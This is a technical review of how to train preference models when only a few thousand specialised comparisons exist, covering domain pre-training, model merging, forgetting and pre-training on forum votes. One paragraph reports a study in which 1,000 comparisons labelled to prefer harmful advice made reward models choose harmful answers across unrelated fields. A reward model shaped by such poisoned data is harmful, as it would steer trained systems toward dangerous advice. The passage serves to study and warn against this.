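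### Skills that stay weak

The hardest part of RM-Bench sets a plain right answer against a wrong one with more detail and formatting. Nvidia's 70B model scored 92.2% when the right answer had the extra detail and formatting, and 47.8% when the wrong one did. The Gemma-based model trained on Skywork's 80,000 selected comparisons fell from 88.9% to 42.1%. People often prefer the more polished answer, usually with good reason, so a small dataset contains few examples that separate polish from correctness. Data collected for that purpose may help somewhat. OffsetBias, a set of about 8,500 comparisons, pairs good answers with well-written ones that contain specific errors, and the 8B OffsetBias model reached 56.9%. The 8B Llama model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* reached 86.5%, but with 26 million comparisons.

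Judging whether an answer follows precise instructions is harder still. On that part of RewardBench 2, Skywork's earlier models scored around 40%. After training on 26 million curated comparisons, the Llama-based 8B model scored 66.2% and the one based on Qwen3 8B only 49.1%. A developer can check instructions such as a word limit or a required format with a short program, which needs no comparisons.

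## What helps when the comparisons come from a specialised field?

Suppose a developer has 2,000 comparisons of answers about investments, each labelled by a finance professional. The developer could fine-tune a chat-tuned model on them directly, train that model on financial text first, or start from a model that already ranks ordinary answers well. The published evidence favours the last option, although little of it uses comparisons made by real experts in a specialised field. Training on financial text has weaker support, and on its own it can ruin a chat-tuned model's ability to follow instructions.

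The kind of extra training that could help depends on what the model gets wrong. For example, an answer might confuse the price-to-earnings ratio with the price-to-book ratio, which compares a company's market price with its value in the accounts. Training on more financial text could help a model that doesn't know the difference, but not one that knows it and still scores confident answers too highly.

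### What next-token training on field text changes

In domain pre-training, the starting model learns to predict each token $x_t$ of texts such as company reports and textbooks from the tokens before it:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

To lower this loss, the model has to learn the field's vocabulary, its usual phrasing and some of its facts. This changes its hidden states, which is how this stage could help a preference model. For example, if correct and incorrect uses of a ratio produce hidden states that are further apart, the scoring layer needs fewer comparisons to separate them.

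But the loss never compares two answers. A text's probability depends on how likely people are to write it, so a mistake repeated in thousands of forum posts can be more probable than the correction. Selecting good texts solves only part of this problem. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) studies language models trained only on the preferred answers from comparisons. It measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a competitor's. It proves that lowering the training loss doesn't necessarily raise the win rate, and that even a model with the lowest possible loss can fall short of the highest possible win rate.

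For example, suppose a model gives the correct valuation of a company in 20% of its answers and the same wrong one in the rest. Someone repeatedly draws two answers and keeps the better one. The kept answer is correct unless both are wrong, so it is correct in $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of cases. A second model that imitates the kept answers perfectly still assigns the wrong valuation a probability of 64%. A preference model trained on the same pairs learns from data in which the correct answer wins whenever the two answers differ.

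### Where the case for domain pre-training comes from

Most later work on the subject builds on *Don't Stop Pretraining*, by Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020). They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. They tested two kinds of extra text. One was a corpus of 2 to 8 billion tokens from the field. The other was the task's own training text without its labels, which is far smaller, so the model went through it 100 times. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs.

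| Task | Labelled examples | No extra text | Field text | Task text | Both | Text from another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
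| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |

Continued pre-training on text from the field helped most in science, where the vocabulary differed most from RoBERTa's original training text. Text from another field usually lowered the score, so the gains didn't come merely from longer training. The largest gain, for citations, is the least certain, because that test has only 139 examples and the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs.

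Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is the task closest to preference modelling. Continued pre-training on two billion tokens of Amazon reviews raised the score on this task by 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs, while continued pre-training on the task's own text raised it by 3.4. The Amazon reviews evidently taught the model little about which reviews people value, even though it learned a good deal about reviews in general.

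For the finance developer, the task's own text would be the prompts and the 4,000 answers. At 300 tokens each, the answers would total about 1.2 million tokens, which takes only minutes to train on. But half of the answers lost their comparison, so it seems wiser to train only on the preferred ones. Yang and colleagues' regularised training is already similar, since it combines the ranking loss with a text loss on the preferred answers alone.

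The 2020 results may not apply as well to current open models. RoBERTa was trained on 160 gigabytes of text, while current models are trained on trillions of tokens that include a lot of finance, law and medicine. Further training on those fields may therefore help them less, much as it failed to help RoBERTa with news, which its original corpus already covered. After further training on 6.7 billion tokens of news, RoBERTa was slightly worse at predicting news text and no better at classifying news by topic.

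### Chat-tuned models can forget how to follow instructions

Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, ran the experiment the finance developer would be considering. They collected about 8 billion tokens, mostly from 70 financial websites and books on 12 financial topics, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict them. That is more than 6,000 times the 1.2 million answer tokens in the developer's dataset.

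The resulting model was worse than the original. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, it fell from 7.89 to 1. Mixing in general text also led to a score of 1. Training on general text alone did the same damage, so the cause was plain next-token training and not the financial content. The mixture gave better average results across financial and general tasks than either kind of text alone, but no version beat the original model on those tasks.

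Ke and colleagues addressed this by mixing plain text with instructions and their answers in a single training stage. They had about 3 million instructions, both financial and general, and cut the plain text down to a similar size. This worked better than training on the text first and the instructions afterwards. They then applied DPO to comparisons made from preparation material for the CFA, a professional exam for financial analysts, to produce the finished model, Llama-Fin.

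| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | After text and instructions | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 7.88 | 7.29 | 7.36 |
| Financial knowledge questions, % | 65.7 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| Sentiment of financial news, % | 73.1 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| CFA questions, easier set, % | 60.6 | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| CFA questions, harder set, % | 34.4 | 35.6 | 55.6 |

Sentiment classification improved by 20 points, but the instruction data included similar tasks with their answers. The model got slightly worse on the financial knowledge questions, where continued pre-training should help most clearly. The harder exam questions are the closest test of the skill needed to judge financial reasoning, and nearly all the improvement on them came from the DPO stage, which used financial comparisons built from about 32,000 prompts. A judge model labelled the data for that stage in two ways. It marked whole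 solutions as right or wrong, so that correct solutions could be paired with incorrect ones. It also found and corrected the first mistake in a solution, so that the corrected step could be paired with the mistaken one.

LoRA is a sensible default for fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons, but it did poorly at this stage. It matched full training when the team used only instructions, and was clearly worse once they added plain text. A developer who wants the benefit of field text therefore probably has to update all the weights, which takes even more compute.

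A similar collapse occurs in smaller models. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 206 million tokens about car repair. Its accuracy on 876 multiple-choice questions fell from 27.1% to 23.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model chose option C 868 times, and C is the right answer to 23.4% of the questions, so the score is almost useless as a measure of what the model had learned about cars.

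After supervised training on instructions and DPO on general comparisons, accuracy rose to 45.3%, compared with 36.5% for Meta's chat-tuned version. That gain combines all three stages, so it isn't clear how much the field text contributed. Kumar and colleagues used about 5,400 GPU-hours to have a larger model expand and clean the text, compared with 118 for the pre-training.

None of these studies measured how this damage affects preference models. A scoring model never has to write an answer, so its hidden states may still be useful even if it scores 1 on MT-Bench. But preference models built from chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored eight to ten points higher than those built from the pretrained version, and domain pre-training on plain text could undo some of that advantage. The risk is clear for a generative judge, because it has to follow the instructions for judging.

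### Direct tests with preference models

A direct test of continued pre-training would be to train one copy of a model on field text, leave another copy alone, fine-tune both on the same expert comparisons and compare their pairwise accuracy. Apparently nobody has published such a test for finance, medicine or law. In mathematics, some researchers have trained models on web text, but with a ranking loss rather than next-token prediction.

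The closest evidence in law comes from *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,331 comparisons of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. People with legal training wrote the marking criteria, and human annotators checked the ranking of each pair.

When prompted to act as a judge without a reasoning step, LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, chose the better answer in 74.7% of comparisons. The general Qwen3 8B, also without a reasoning step, did so in 76.6%. LegalOne was 8 points better on legal knowledge and 16.5 points worse on legal writing. This would be expected if specialised training supplies facts but doesn't teach a model to judge, though other differences between the two models could also explain it.

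Huang, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned two general models on legal comparisons. They had GPT-5.2 score six answers to each question against a reference answer, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark in percent.

| Method | Legal comparisons for training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | 75.7 | 65.8 |
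| Prompted judge that sees a reference answer | None | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Scoring model, Bradley-Terry loss | 6,000 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Scoring model, Bradley-Terry loss | 39,000 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Judge trained by reinforcement learning | 6,000 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Judge trained by reinforcement learning | 39,000 | 79.0 | 70.8 |

With 6,000 comparisons, the scoring model built from Qwen2.5 was 7 points better than Qwen2.5 prompted as a judge, while the one built from Qwen3 was 7 points worse than Qwen3 prompted as a judge. The sampling error is about 2.3 points either way. Qwen3 was a much better judge than Qwen2.5 when prompted but produced the weaker scoring model, which is another reason not to choose a starting model by how well it judges when prompted.

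The labels may partly explain these modest results. Pairing the best of six answers with the worst produces wide gaps in quality, while the benchmark excludes pairs that are too easy. Real experts might choose closer and more informative pairs. The team notes that reinforcement learning on the same 6,000 questions had worked well for a language model, so the questions are probably not the problem.

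The most useful result for the finance developer came from a model with no legal training. The Qwen3-based 8B model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on 26 million general comparisons, scored 78.1%, 5.2 points higher than the Qwen3 scoring model trained on 39,000 legal comparisons. The obvious next step is to fine-tune the Skywork model on the legal data, but apparently nobody has done this.

The Llama-based model from the same project scored only 70.9% on the legal benchmark, although it beats the Qwen3-based one by about six points on RewardBench 2. This is most likely because the legal benchmark is in Chinese, which Alibaba's Qwen models handle better. A general leaderboard can therefore rank two candidates in the wrong order for a particular field, so a few hundred of the developer's own comparisons are a better test.

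Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) tested models that read both images and text, and found that both general and medical models agreed only moderately with clinicians. Developers of medical preference models have often fine-tuned a general chat model directly. *GFRIEND* (2025) used Llama 3 8B Instruct with 3,000 comparisons from a medical question site and held out another 500. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), six experts rated 500 multiple-choice questions on five clinical criteria. The team then trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to predict the ratings and used it to rate the other 15,500 questions. Neither project compared direct fine-tuning with domain pre-training.

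### Adding knowledge without pre-training

If a preference model lacks facts, the developer can put them in the prompt. Showing Qwen3 8B a reference answer raised its accuracy on legal comparisons by 6.6 points, more than any of the fine-tuning did. It also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest judge in the test, from 86.9% to 91.8%. But someone has to write or find a reference answer for every prompt, which is realistic for exam questions and much less so for open requests for advice.

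Facts about the field can also be used when labelling the training data. *Fin-PRM* (2025) describes a preference model for steps of financial reasoning. A language model first extracts terms and their definitions, such as "price-to-book ratio", from explanations written by experts. The labelling process then checks the reasoning against this collection. This reduces the number of wrong labels, but the finished preference model still needs enough financial knowledge to recognise similar errors by itself.

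A third method borrows the knowledge of a specialised model that someone else has already trained. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, averaged the weights of a general preference model and a language model fine-tuned on mathematics or code. Both came from the same pretrained model, with weights $\theta_0$. If $\theta_P$ are the weights of the preference model and $\theta_F$ those of the field's language model, the merged weights are

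$$\theta = \lambda\theta_F + (1-\lambda)\theta_P = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_F - \theta_0) + (1-\lambda)(\theta_P - \theta_0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.35$, the merged model keeps 65% of the changes from preference training and adds 35% of the changes from field-specific training. It takes its scoring layer from the preference model. Merging needs no further training, only a small set of comparisons from the field to choose $\lambda$.

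With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons rose from 68.2% to 79.6% after merging with one mathematics model and to 85.2% with another. Accuracy also rose by 5 to 7 points on code but fell by about 3 points on Chat Hard. When the merged models picked one of 16 solutions to each school mathematics problem, about 40.6% of the picks were correct, up from 35.3% before merging. A Mistral preference model gained 30 points on the mathematics comparisons but only 2.4 points in the same best-of-16 test.

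This is the best evidence that next-token training in a field can help a preference model, because the field models were trained on example solutions rather than comparisons. But those examples were worked answers to questions, which are closer than company reports to the text a preference model scores. Lin and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, and list medicine, finance and law as open questions. The field model and the preference model must also have the same architecture, so a developer whose preference model is a Qwen cannot use a financial Llama.

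They also tried fine-tuning the preference model on the small set they had used to choose $\lambda$. Accuracy on the mathematics part of that set rose from 84.4% to 90.2%, but on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons it rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning on 2,000 comparisons, because the set probably contained only about 30 comparisons in mathematics and 80 in code, judging by the steps between the reported scores.

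### Learning general preferences first

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, asked whether a preference model learns specialised preferences better after learning general ones. They had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 questions four times, as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk show host. Each role stood for one domain, in which its answer counted as better than the other three roles' answers and an ordinary answer. That made 52,000 comparisons per domain, and the team kept 5% of them for testing.

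They started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model, and Alpaca 7B, a version of it trained on example answers. In some runs, they trained the model directly on the specialised comparisons. In others, they first trained it on about 91,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, or on a larger mixture that added comparisons from two more sources. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the specialised comparisons.

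| Starting model | General stage | Academic | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 75.3 | 71.5 | 85.0 | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| Alpaca | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.2 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| LLaMA | None | 73.9 | 72.3 | 85.3 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| LLaMA | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 80.9 | 78.2 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA | Larger mixture | 81.4 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 |

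The general stage added 5.2 points for LLaMA and 2.4 for Alpaca. Alpaca's smaller gain is consistent with the idea that an extra training stage helps less when a model has already had one, although Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted its example answers. Adding more general data to the first stage didn't improve the result.

The experiment is weak evidence about expert judgement. The preference model only had to recognise which role had written an answer, and distinguishing a researcher from a talk show host takes no expertise. ChatGPT playing four roles also can't reproduce the disagreements within four real groups of people. The datasets weren't small either, with nearly 50,000 training comparisons per domain. The models made a single pass at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about 770 updates, so some of the gain from the general stage may simply have come from longer training.

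In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) used target datasets the same size as the finance developer's. They took 2,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 2,000 about harmlessness from Anthropic's data, and asked which general comparisons would best prepare a model for each.

The method turns each comparison into a list of numbers that represents the preference in it. A model reads both answers, followed by a special token, and learns to predict which answer won. Its hidden state at that token is the list of numbers. The method then selects the 80,000 comparisons from a large public pool whose lists are most similar, on average, to those of the target set. The preference model trains on these first and then on the target comparisons. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons.

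| General stage before the 2,000 target comparisons | Llama 3 8B Instruct, helpfulness | Llama 3 8B Instruct, harmlessness | Mistral 7B Instruct, helpfulness | Mistral 7B Instruct, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| 80,000 random comparisons | 71.2 | 72.4 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| 80,000 selected by ordinary hidden states | 73.0 | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| 80,000 selected by preference representations | 75.1 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 67.7 |

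Randomly chosen general comparisons made almost no difference, while the best selection added 3.6 to 4.6 points. Using 80,000 comparisons worked better than using 100,000 in tests of the answers that the preference models selected or trained language models to write. The benefit to a chat-tuned model seems to depend on how closely the general comparisons resemble the target rather than on their number.

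A finance developer should expect a smaller gain than the bottom row shows. The model that produced the representations had trained on 849,000 comparisons, including 86,000 from Anthropic's data, the source of the target sets. Its representations therefore reflected the target preferences far better than training on 2,000 labels could have achieved. Selecting by ordinary hidden states avoids this problem because they come straight from the starting model, and it still added 1.7 to 2.5 points for Llama. It also takes much less computation, since training the representation model took more than 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

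Helpfulness and harmlessness are general preferences, so the public pool contained plenty of similar comparisons, but it may contain very few that resemble an expert's choice between two valuations. The legal results suggest that general training still transfers to an unfamiliar field, but they come from a model trained on 26 million curated comparisons, which few developers could reproduce. A more practical option is to download such a model and fine-tune it on the 2,000 specialised comparisons.

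### Why a specialised model forgets, and what prevents it

Fine-tuning on one kind of comparison can undo what a model learned from another, because both depend on the same weights. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score gap for a financial comparison and $\Delta_j$ the gap for a general one. After one step of gradient descent on the financial comparison with learning rate $\eta$, the general gap changes by approximately

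$$\eta\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta_i))\;\nabla_\theta \Delta_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \Delta_j.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the financial comparison also improves the general one. If they point in opposite directions, the gap on the general comparison shrinks and may change sign. This can happen when finance experts prefer a short answer full of caveats and ordinary users prefer a long and confident one. The loss does not correct this change, because the general comparison is no longer in the training data.

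Cheng and colleagues saw this in all four domains, where accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness fell as the model learned the special preferences. They found two remedies. One was to use the larger mixture in the general stage, which preserved more of the general ability but cost 0.9 points on the special comparisons. The other was to add a next-token loss on the preferred answers during the special stage:

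$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \mu L_{\text{text}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the model kept much more of its general ability, and its average accuracy on the special comparisons fell only from 83.1% to 82.9%. With $\mu = 1$, the loss of special accuracy was significant. Using the text loss in the general stage was less attractive because it lowered general accuracy from the start. The successful version closely resembles the regularisation that Yang and colleagues recommend for small datasets, so the finance developer could use one extra term both to preserve general ability and to regularise training on limited data.

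Another option is to mix general comparisons into the special stage, which puts $\Delta_j$ back into the loss so that it influences training again. The Llama-Fin experiments suggest that mixing matters less for comparisons than for plain text, since DPO on financial examples alone worked about as well as DPO on a mixture of financial and general ones. This may not hold for the plain Bradley-Terry loss. DPO measures every change against the original model's probabilities, which limits how far the model moves from them, and the Bradley-Terry loss has no such limit.

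*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows that a preference learned from a small dataset in one field can carry over to others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 medical or 1,000 financial comparisons that taught it to prefer harmful advice, then tested it in seven fields. The preference model trained on finance chose the harmful answer in 97% of medical comparisons and in all legal and home safety comparisons. The one trained on medicine chose it in 83% of financial comparisons and 97% of legal ones. Language models trained on the same financial data with DPO were less affected. They gave the harmful answer a higher probability in 60% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the field.

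Honest experts wouldn't produce such labels, but the result suggests that 1,000 comparisons can change a preference model's judgement on subjects they don't cover. If the developer's few annotators share a harmless habit, such as a dislike of bullet points, the model may apply it to every subject. The developer should test the model on general comparisons, including safety ones, before and after fine-tuning. A model that will only score financial answers can get somewhat worse at judging casual chat, but it shouldn't get worse on safety, because people also ask financial advisers for help with fraud.

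### Separate small specialists

A developer who works in several fields can also train a separate preference model for each, accepting that each model will be poor outside its own field. *Tiny Reward Models* tested this with ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in hidden words. Its input is an instruction such as "Which response is safer?" followed by two answers, and it fills in the number of the better one. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with Chat and Chat Hard combined.

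| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million weights each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for everything, 400 million weights | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150 million weights each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The three small specialists beat the single larger model overall, with only slightly more weights in total. The data mixture may partly explain this. HH-RLHF supplied 161,000 of the roughly 279,000 comparisons in the joint training set, and larger models trained on that dataset had also done badly on difficult chat. The reasoning specialist was not trained on those comparisons, so its advantage may come from cleaner data as much as from specialisation.

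The specialist models weren't trained on small datasets either. The reasoning model used about 55,000 comparisons, the safety model 42,000 and the chat model more than 180,000. A model with 400 million weights also stores much less information about finance than one with 8 billion, and 2,000 labels can't make up the difference. The design makes more sense for a developer who has to score millions of answers cheaply, perhaps using a larger preference model to produce most of the labels.

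Chat was the specialists' weakest area, and ModernBERT, unlike most chat-tuned models, had never trained on conversations. Adding one pass of supervised training on a public set of conversations raised the chat score from 78.8% to 83.9%. This is a rare case in which training on example text clearly helped a preference model, and the starting model had lacked that kind of text. A chat-tuned model with 8 billion weights already has training in conversation, and probably lacks only a little in mainstream finance. It could lack more on a company's internal products or a little-known tax code.

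Averaging the weights of the three specialists did not produce a model that worked well in every area. The successful merges in *DogeRM* combined a single preference model with language models, so they involved only one scoring layer. A developer with several fields can instead keep one shared starting model and train a separate LoRA correction and scoring layer for each field. Each correction is small, and training for one field can't erase what was learned for another. The program that uses the scores then needs a way to identify which field a prompt belongs to.

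## Does first training on millions of public votes help?

Training first on public votes helps a pretrained model that will be fine-tuned on only a few thousand target comparisons. In the largest published test, preference pre-training on 15 million pairs of forum answers raised a 7B model's average accuracy over 18 tests by 2.6 points when it was then fine-tuned on 7,000 target comparisons, and by 1.3 points with 800,000. But both main studies of the method appear to have started from pretrained models, and starting from a chat-tuned model would probably have provided a good part of the same gain without this extra training.

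### Turning votes into comparisons

The method comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The researchers, at Anthropic, expected good human comparisons to stay scarce. They therefore added a stage between ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning, in which the model ranked pairs of texts from three public sources:

- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question.
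- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of discussion threads that differ only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment had more votes counted as better. The team used only about fifty forums that it considered good.
- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that undid suspected vandalism. The restored text counted as better than the vandalised one.

On Stack Exchange, an answer with $u$ votes got a score of $\log_2(1+u)$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. The team then paired answers with different scores. For example, someone on the physics site asked whether a planet that doesn't rotate would have gravity. A short answer with four votes says that everything with mass has gravity. A much longer one, with no votes, digresses to tidal locking and the moons of Pluto. Their scores are 2 and 0, so they form a pair. Answers with 11 and 12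 votes would both score 4, so the team would not pair them.

Votes also depend on timing, because an early comment has more time to collect them and more readers to vote on it. Stanford Human Preferences, a set of 385,000 Reddit comparisons, corrects for this. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still has the higher score. Askell and colleagues describe no such correction, so some of their pairs probably favor comments for being posted early.

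### Gains with 500 and 5,000 comparisons

The team pre-trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on a mixture of all three sources, about 70% of it from Stack Exchange. They then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets and compared its accuracy with that of a model fine-tuned without the vote stage.

With 500 fine-tuning comparisons, the vote stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about one billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000, the large models still gained, but less. This is consistent with models learning some of the same things from votes and target comparisons. All three sources of votes helped, even on datasets that had little in common with them.

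Only one of the seven datasets, a set of human choices between two summaries of the same text, resembles what preference models usually predict. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a description, and the other five test moral judgements, such as whether an action is acceptable. The team also tested each model on held-out examples from the dataset it had been fine-tuned on, so the results don't show whether training on votes first helps with unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

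#### The vote stage needs a text loss

Training on the ranking loss alone worked badly. It helped when there were very few fine-tuning comparisons, but with more of them the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. The researchers suspect that the model learned trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words, because these predict votes fairly well. Their remedy was to train the model to write the better text of each pair at the same time:

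$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{BT}} + L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the better text. The two losses had equal weight. This is the same idea as the regularised training that Yang and colleagues recommend for small datasets, though they give the text loss a weight of only 0.01.

The team also tried the text loss alone, which makes the stage a form of domain pre-training. One of these runs used Reddit text before fine-tuning on the summaries, most of which are of Reddit posts. It did about as well as a run without the extra stage, while the combined loss, which includes comparisons, did clearly better than both. Few studies compare the two kinds of continued pre-training side by side. These models had already trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from the web, so the result may differ for a field that barely appears in the starting model's training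 data.

#### Binarisation

Another change made the votes transfer better. In place of each ranked pair, the team trained on two comparisons in which the text stays the same and only a label in front of it changes. If $A$ is the short answer about gravity and $B$ the long one, the ranked pair $A \succ B$ becomes

$$\text{GOOD}{:}A \succ \text{BAD}{:}A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{BAD}{:}B \succ \text{GOOD}{:}B.$$

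The model learns that "GOOD" belongs in front of the short answer and "BAD" in front of the long one. The loss for the pair changes from $-\log \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$ to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{GOOD}{:}A) - r(\text{BAD}{:}A)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(\text{BAD}{:}B) - r(\text{GOOD}{:}B)\big).$$

No term compares $A$ with $B$. Suppose the model scores the short answer 0.3 with "GOOD" in front and −0.7 with "BAD", and the long answer 2.0 with "GOOD" and 2.4 with "BAD". Both comparisons are correct, with gaps of 1.0 and 0.4, although the long answer scores higher than the short one with either label. The model has learned to tell good answers from bad ones without having to put all answers on a single scale.

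Binarised pre-training beat the ranked version by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning comparisons and by about 2 points with 5,000. The result surprised some of the researchers, because preference models are meant to rank. Their explanation is that ranked pre-training teaches the model one particular order of texts. If the target task orders texts differently, fine-tuning must first use some of its comparisons to "unscramble" the old order, and binarised pre-training leaves less to undo.

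They tested this with artificial data. They put 676 symbols, the two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ, in a random order and used this as the target ranking. Some models first trained on the target ranking after 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another first learned only which symbols were in the upper half. All then trained on the target ranking itself. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more comparisons a model needed, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a model with no first stage. The model that first learned only the upper half did about as well as one that started with a moderately scrambled ranking.

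Binarisation is therefore a compromise, because a ranked first stage works better if its preferences are close to the target's but can do harm if they conflict. This agrees with the results for specialised fields, where general comparisons chosen for their similarity to the target helped far more than randomly chosen ones.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the explanation for it. Binarising doubles the number of pairs, so one pass through the data gives twice as many updates. Also, in four of the seven fine-tuning datasets, the answer is one of two labels, such as acceptable or unacceptable, so the format closely matches the binarised pairs. A developer whose target data consist of ordinary ranked answers might see a smaller benefit.

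### Fifteen million votes from Stack Exchange

Four years later, in *WorldPM*, the Qwen team at Alibaba, with Fudan University, studied whether preference pre-training keeps improving as the data and the model grow, as next-token training does.

To choose a forum, they collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora and trained Qwen2.5 7B on each set. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with no fine-tuning afterwards. GPT-4 labelled the RMB benchmark, and people then checked the labels. The filtered sets leave out pairs that an existing 72B preference model ranked differently from the vote.

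| Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, checked answers | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 84.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 62.9 | 62.2 |

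Training on Stack Exchange gave the best results on every test. The filtering results may explain this, since dropping the disputed pairs raised Quora's RewardBench score by 16.4 points but Stack Exchange's by only 0.5. The team attributes the difference to stricter moderation on Stack Exchange, which also seems to remove very short replies.

The topic of the training pairs hardly mattered. A model trained only on answers about mathematics judged general chat almost as well as one trained on all topics. The vote margin didn't matter much either. Pairs one or two votes apart gave roughly the same accuracy as pairs more than ten votes apart. The model seems to learn mostly general qualities from these votes, such as whether an answer addresses the question and includes an explanation. A developer building a finance model could therefore use votes from a programming site, but shouldn't expect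 them to teach the model about finance.

The team decided against filtering the main dataset. When they trained a model on the pairs they had filtered out, it scored far below chance, reaching only 15.8% on RewardBench with the most strongly disputed pairs. Reversing its choices would give 84.2%, nearly as good as a model trained on the pairs they kept. They conclude that filtering mostly trains the new model to copy the old one, and that the disputed votes express real preferences. The first conclusion is fair, but the second is harder to accept. The same model chose the correct answer in only 35% of the PPE comparisons that programs had checked, so those votes are a poor guide to correctness, whatever the voters meant by them. Keeping them seems to do little harm, because filtering improved the Stack Exchange results by no more than two points on any test.

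For the main run, the team gathered every usable pair from Stack Exchange, about 15 million. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in one pass through the data, with about 10,000 pairs in each update. The paper describes only the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without the "GOOD" and "BAD" labels or the text loss that Askell and colleagues had found helpful. Larger updates or larger starting models may make these additions unnecessary, but the Qwen team doesn't report testing this.

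### What more votes improve

The team measured progress by the Bradley-Terry loss on outside test sets and sorted these into three groups.

Adversarial tests pair a sound answer with one that contains a planted error or is well written but off topic. On these tests, the loss fell as a power law for every model size, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same percentage. This is encouraging for small datasets, because spotting polished wrong answers is the skill models learn least well from them.

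On the six objective tests, which have correct answers, the effect depended on model size. The 1.5B model improved on none of them. The 7B model improved a little on a coding test and on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, but got worse on harder coding and science tests. The 72B model improved on all six. A plausible reason is that Stack Exchange voters tend to favour correct answers, but a model can learn this from the votes only if it can tell which answers are correct. A smaller model would have to fit the votes using other features of the answers.

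The team used three subjective tests, which contain opinions about which answer is better. These opinions are users' votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and GPT-4 labels from RMB. At every model size, the loss on these tests soon stopped falling or even rose.

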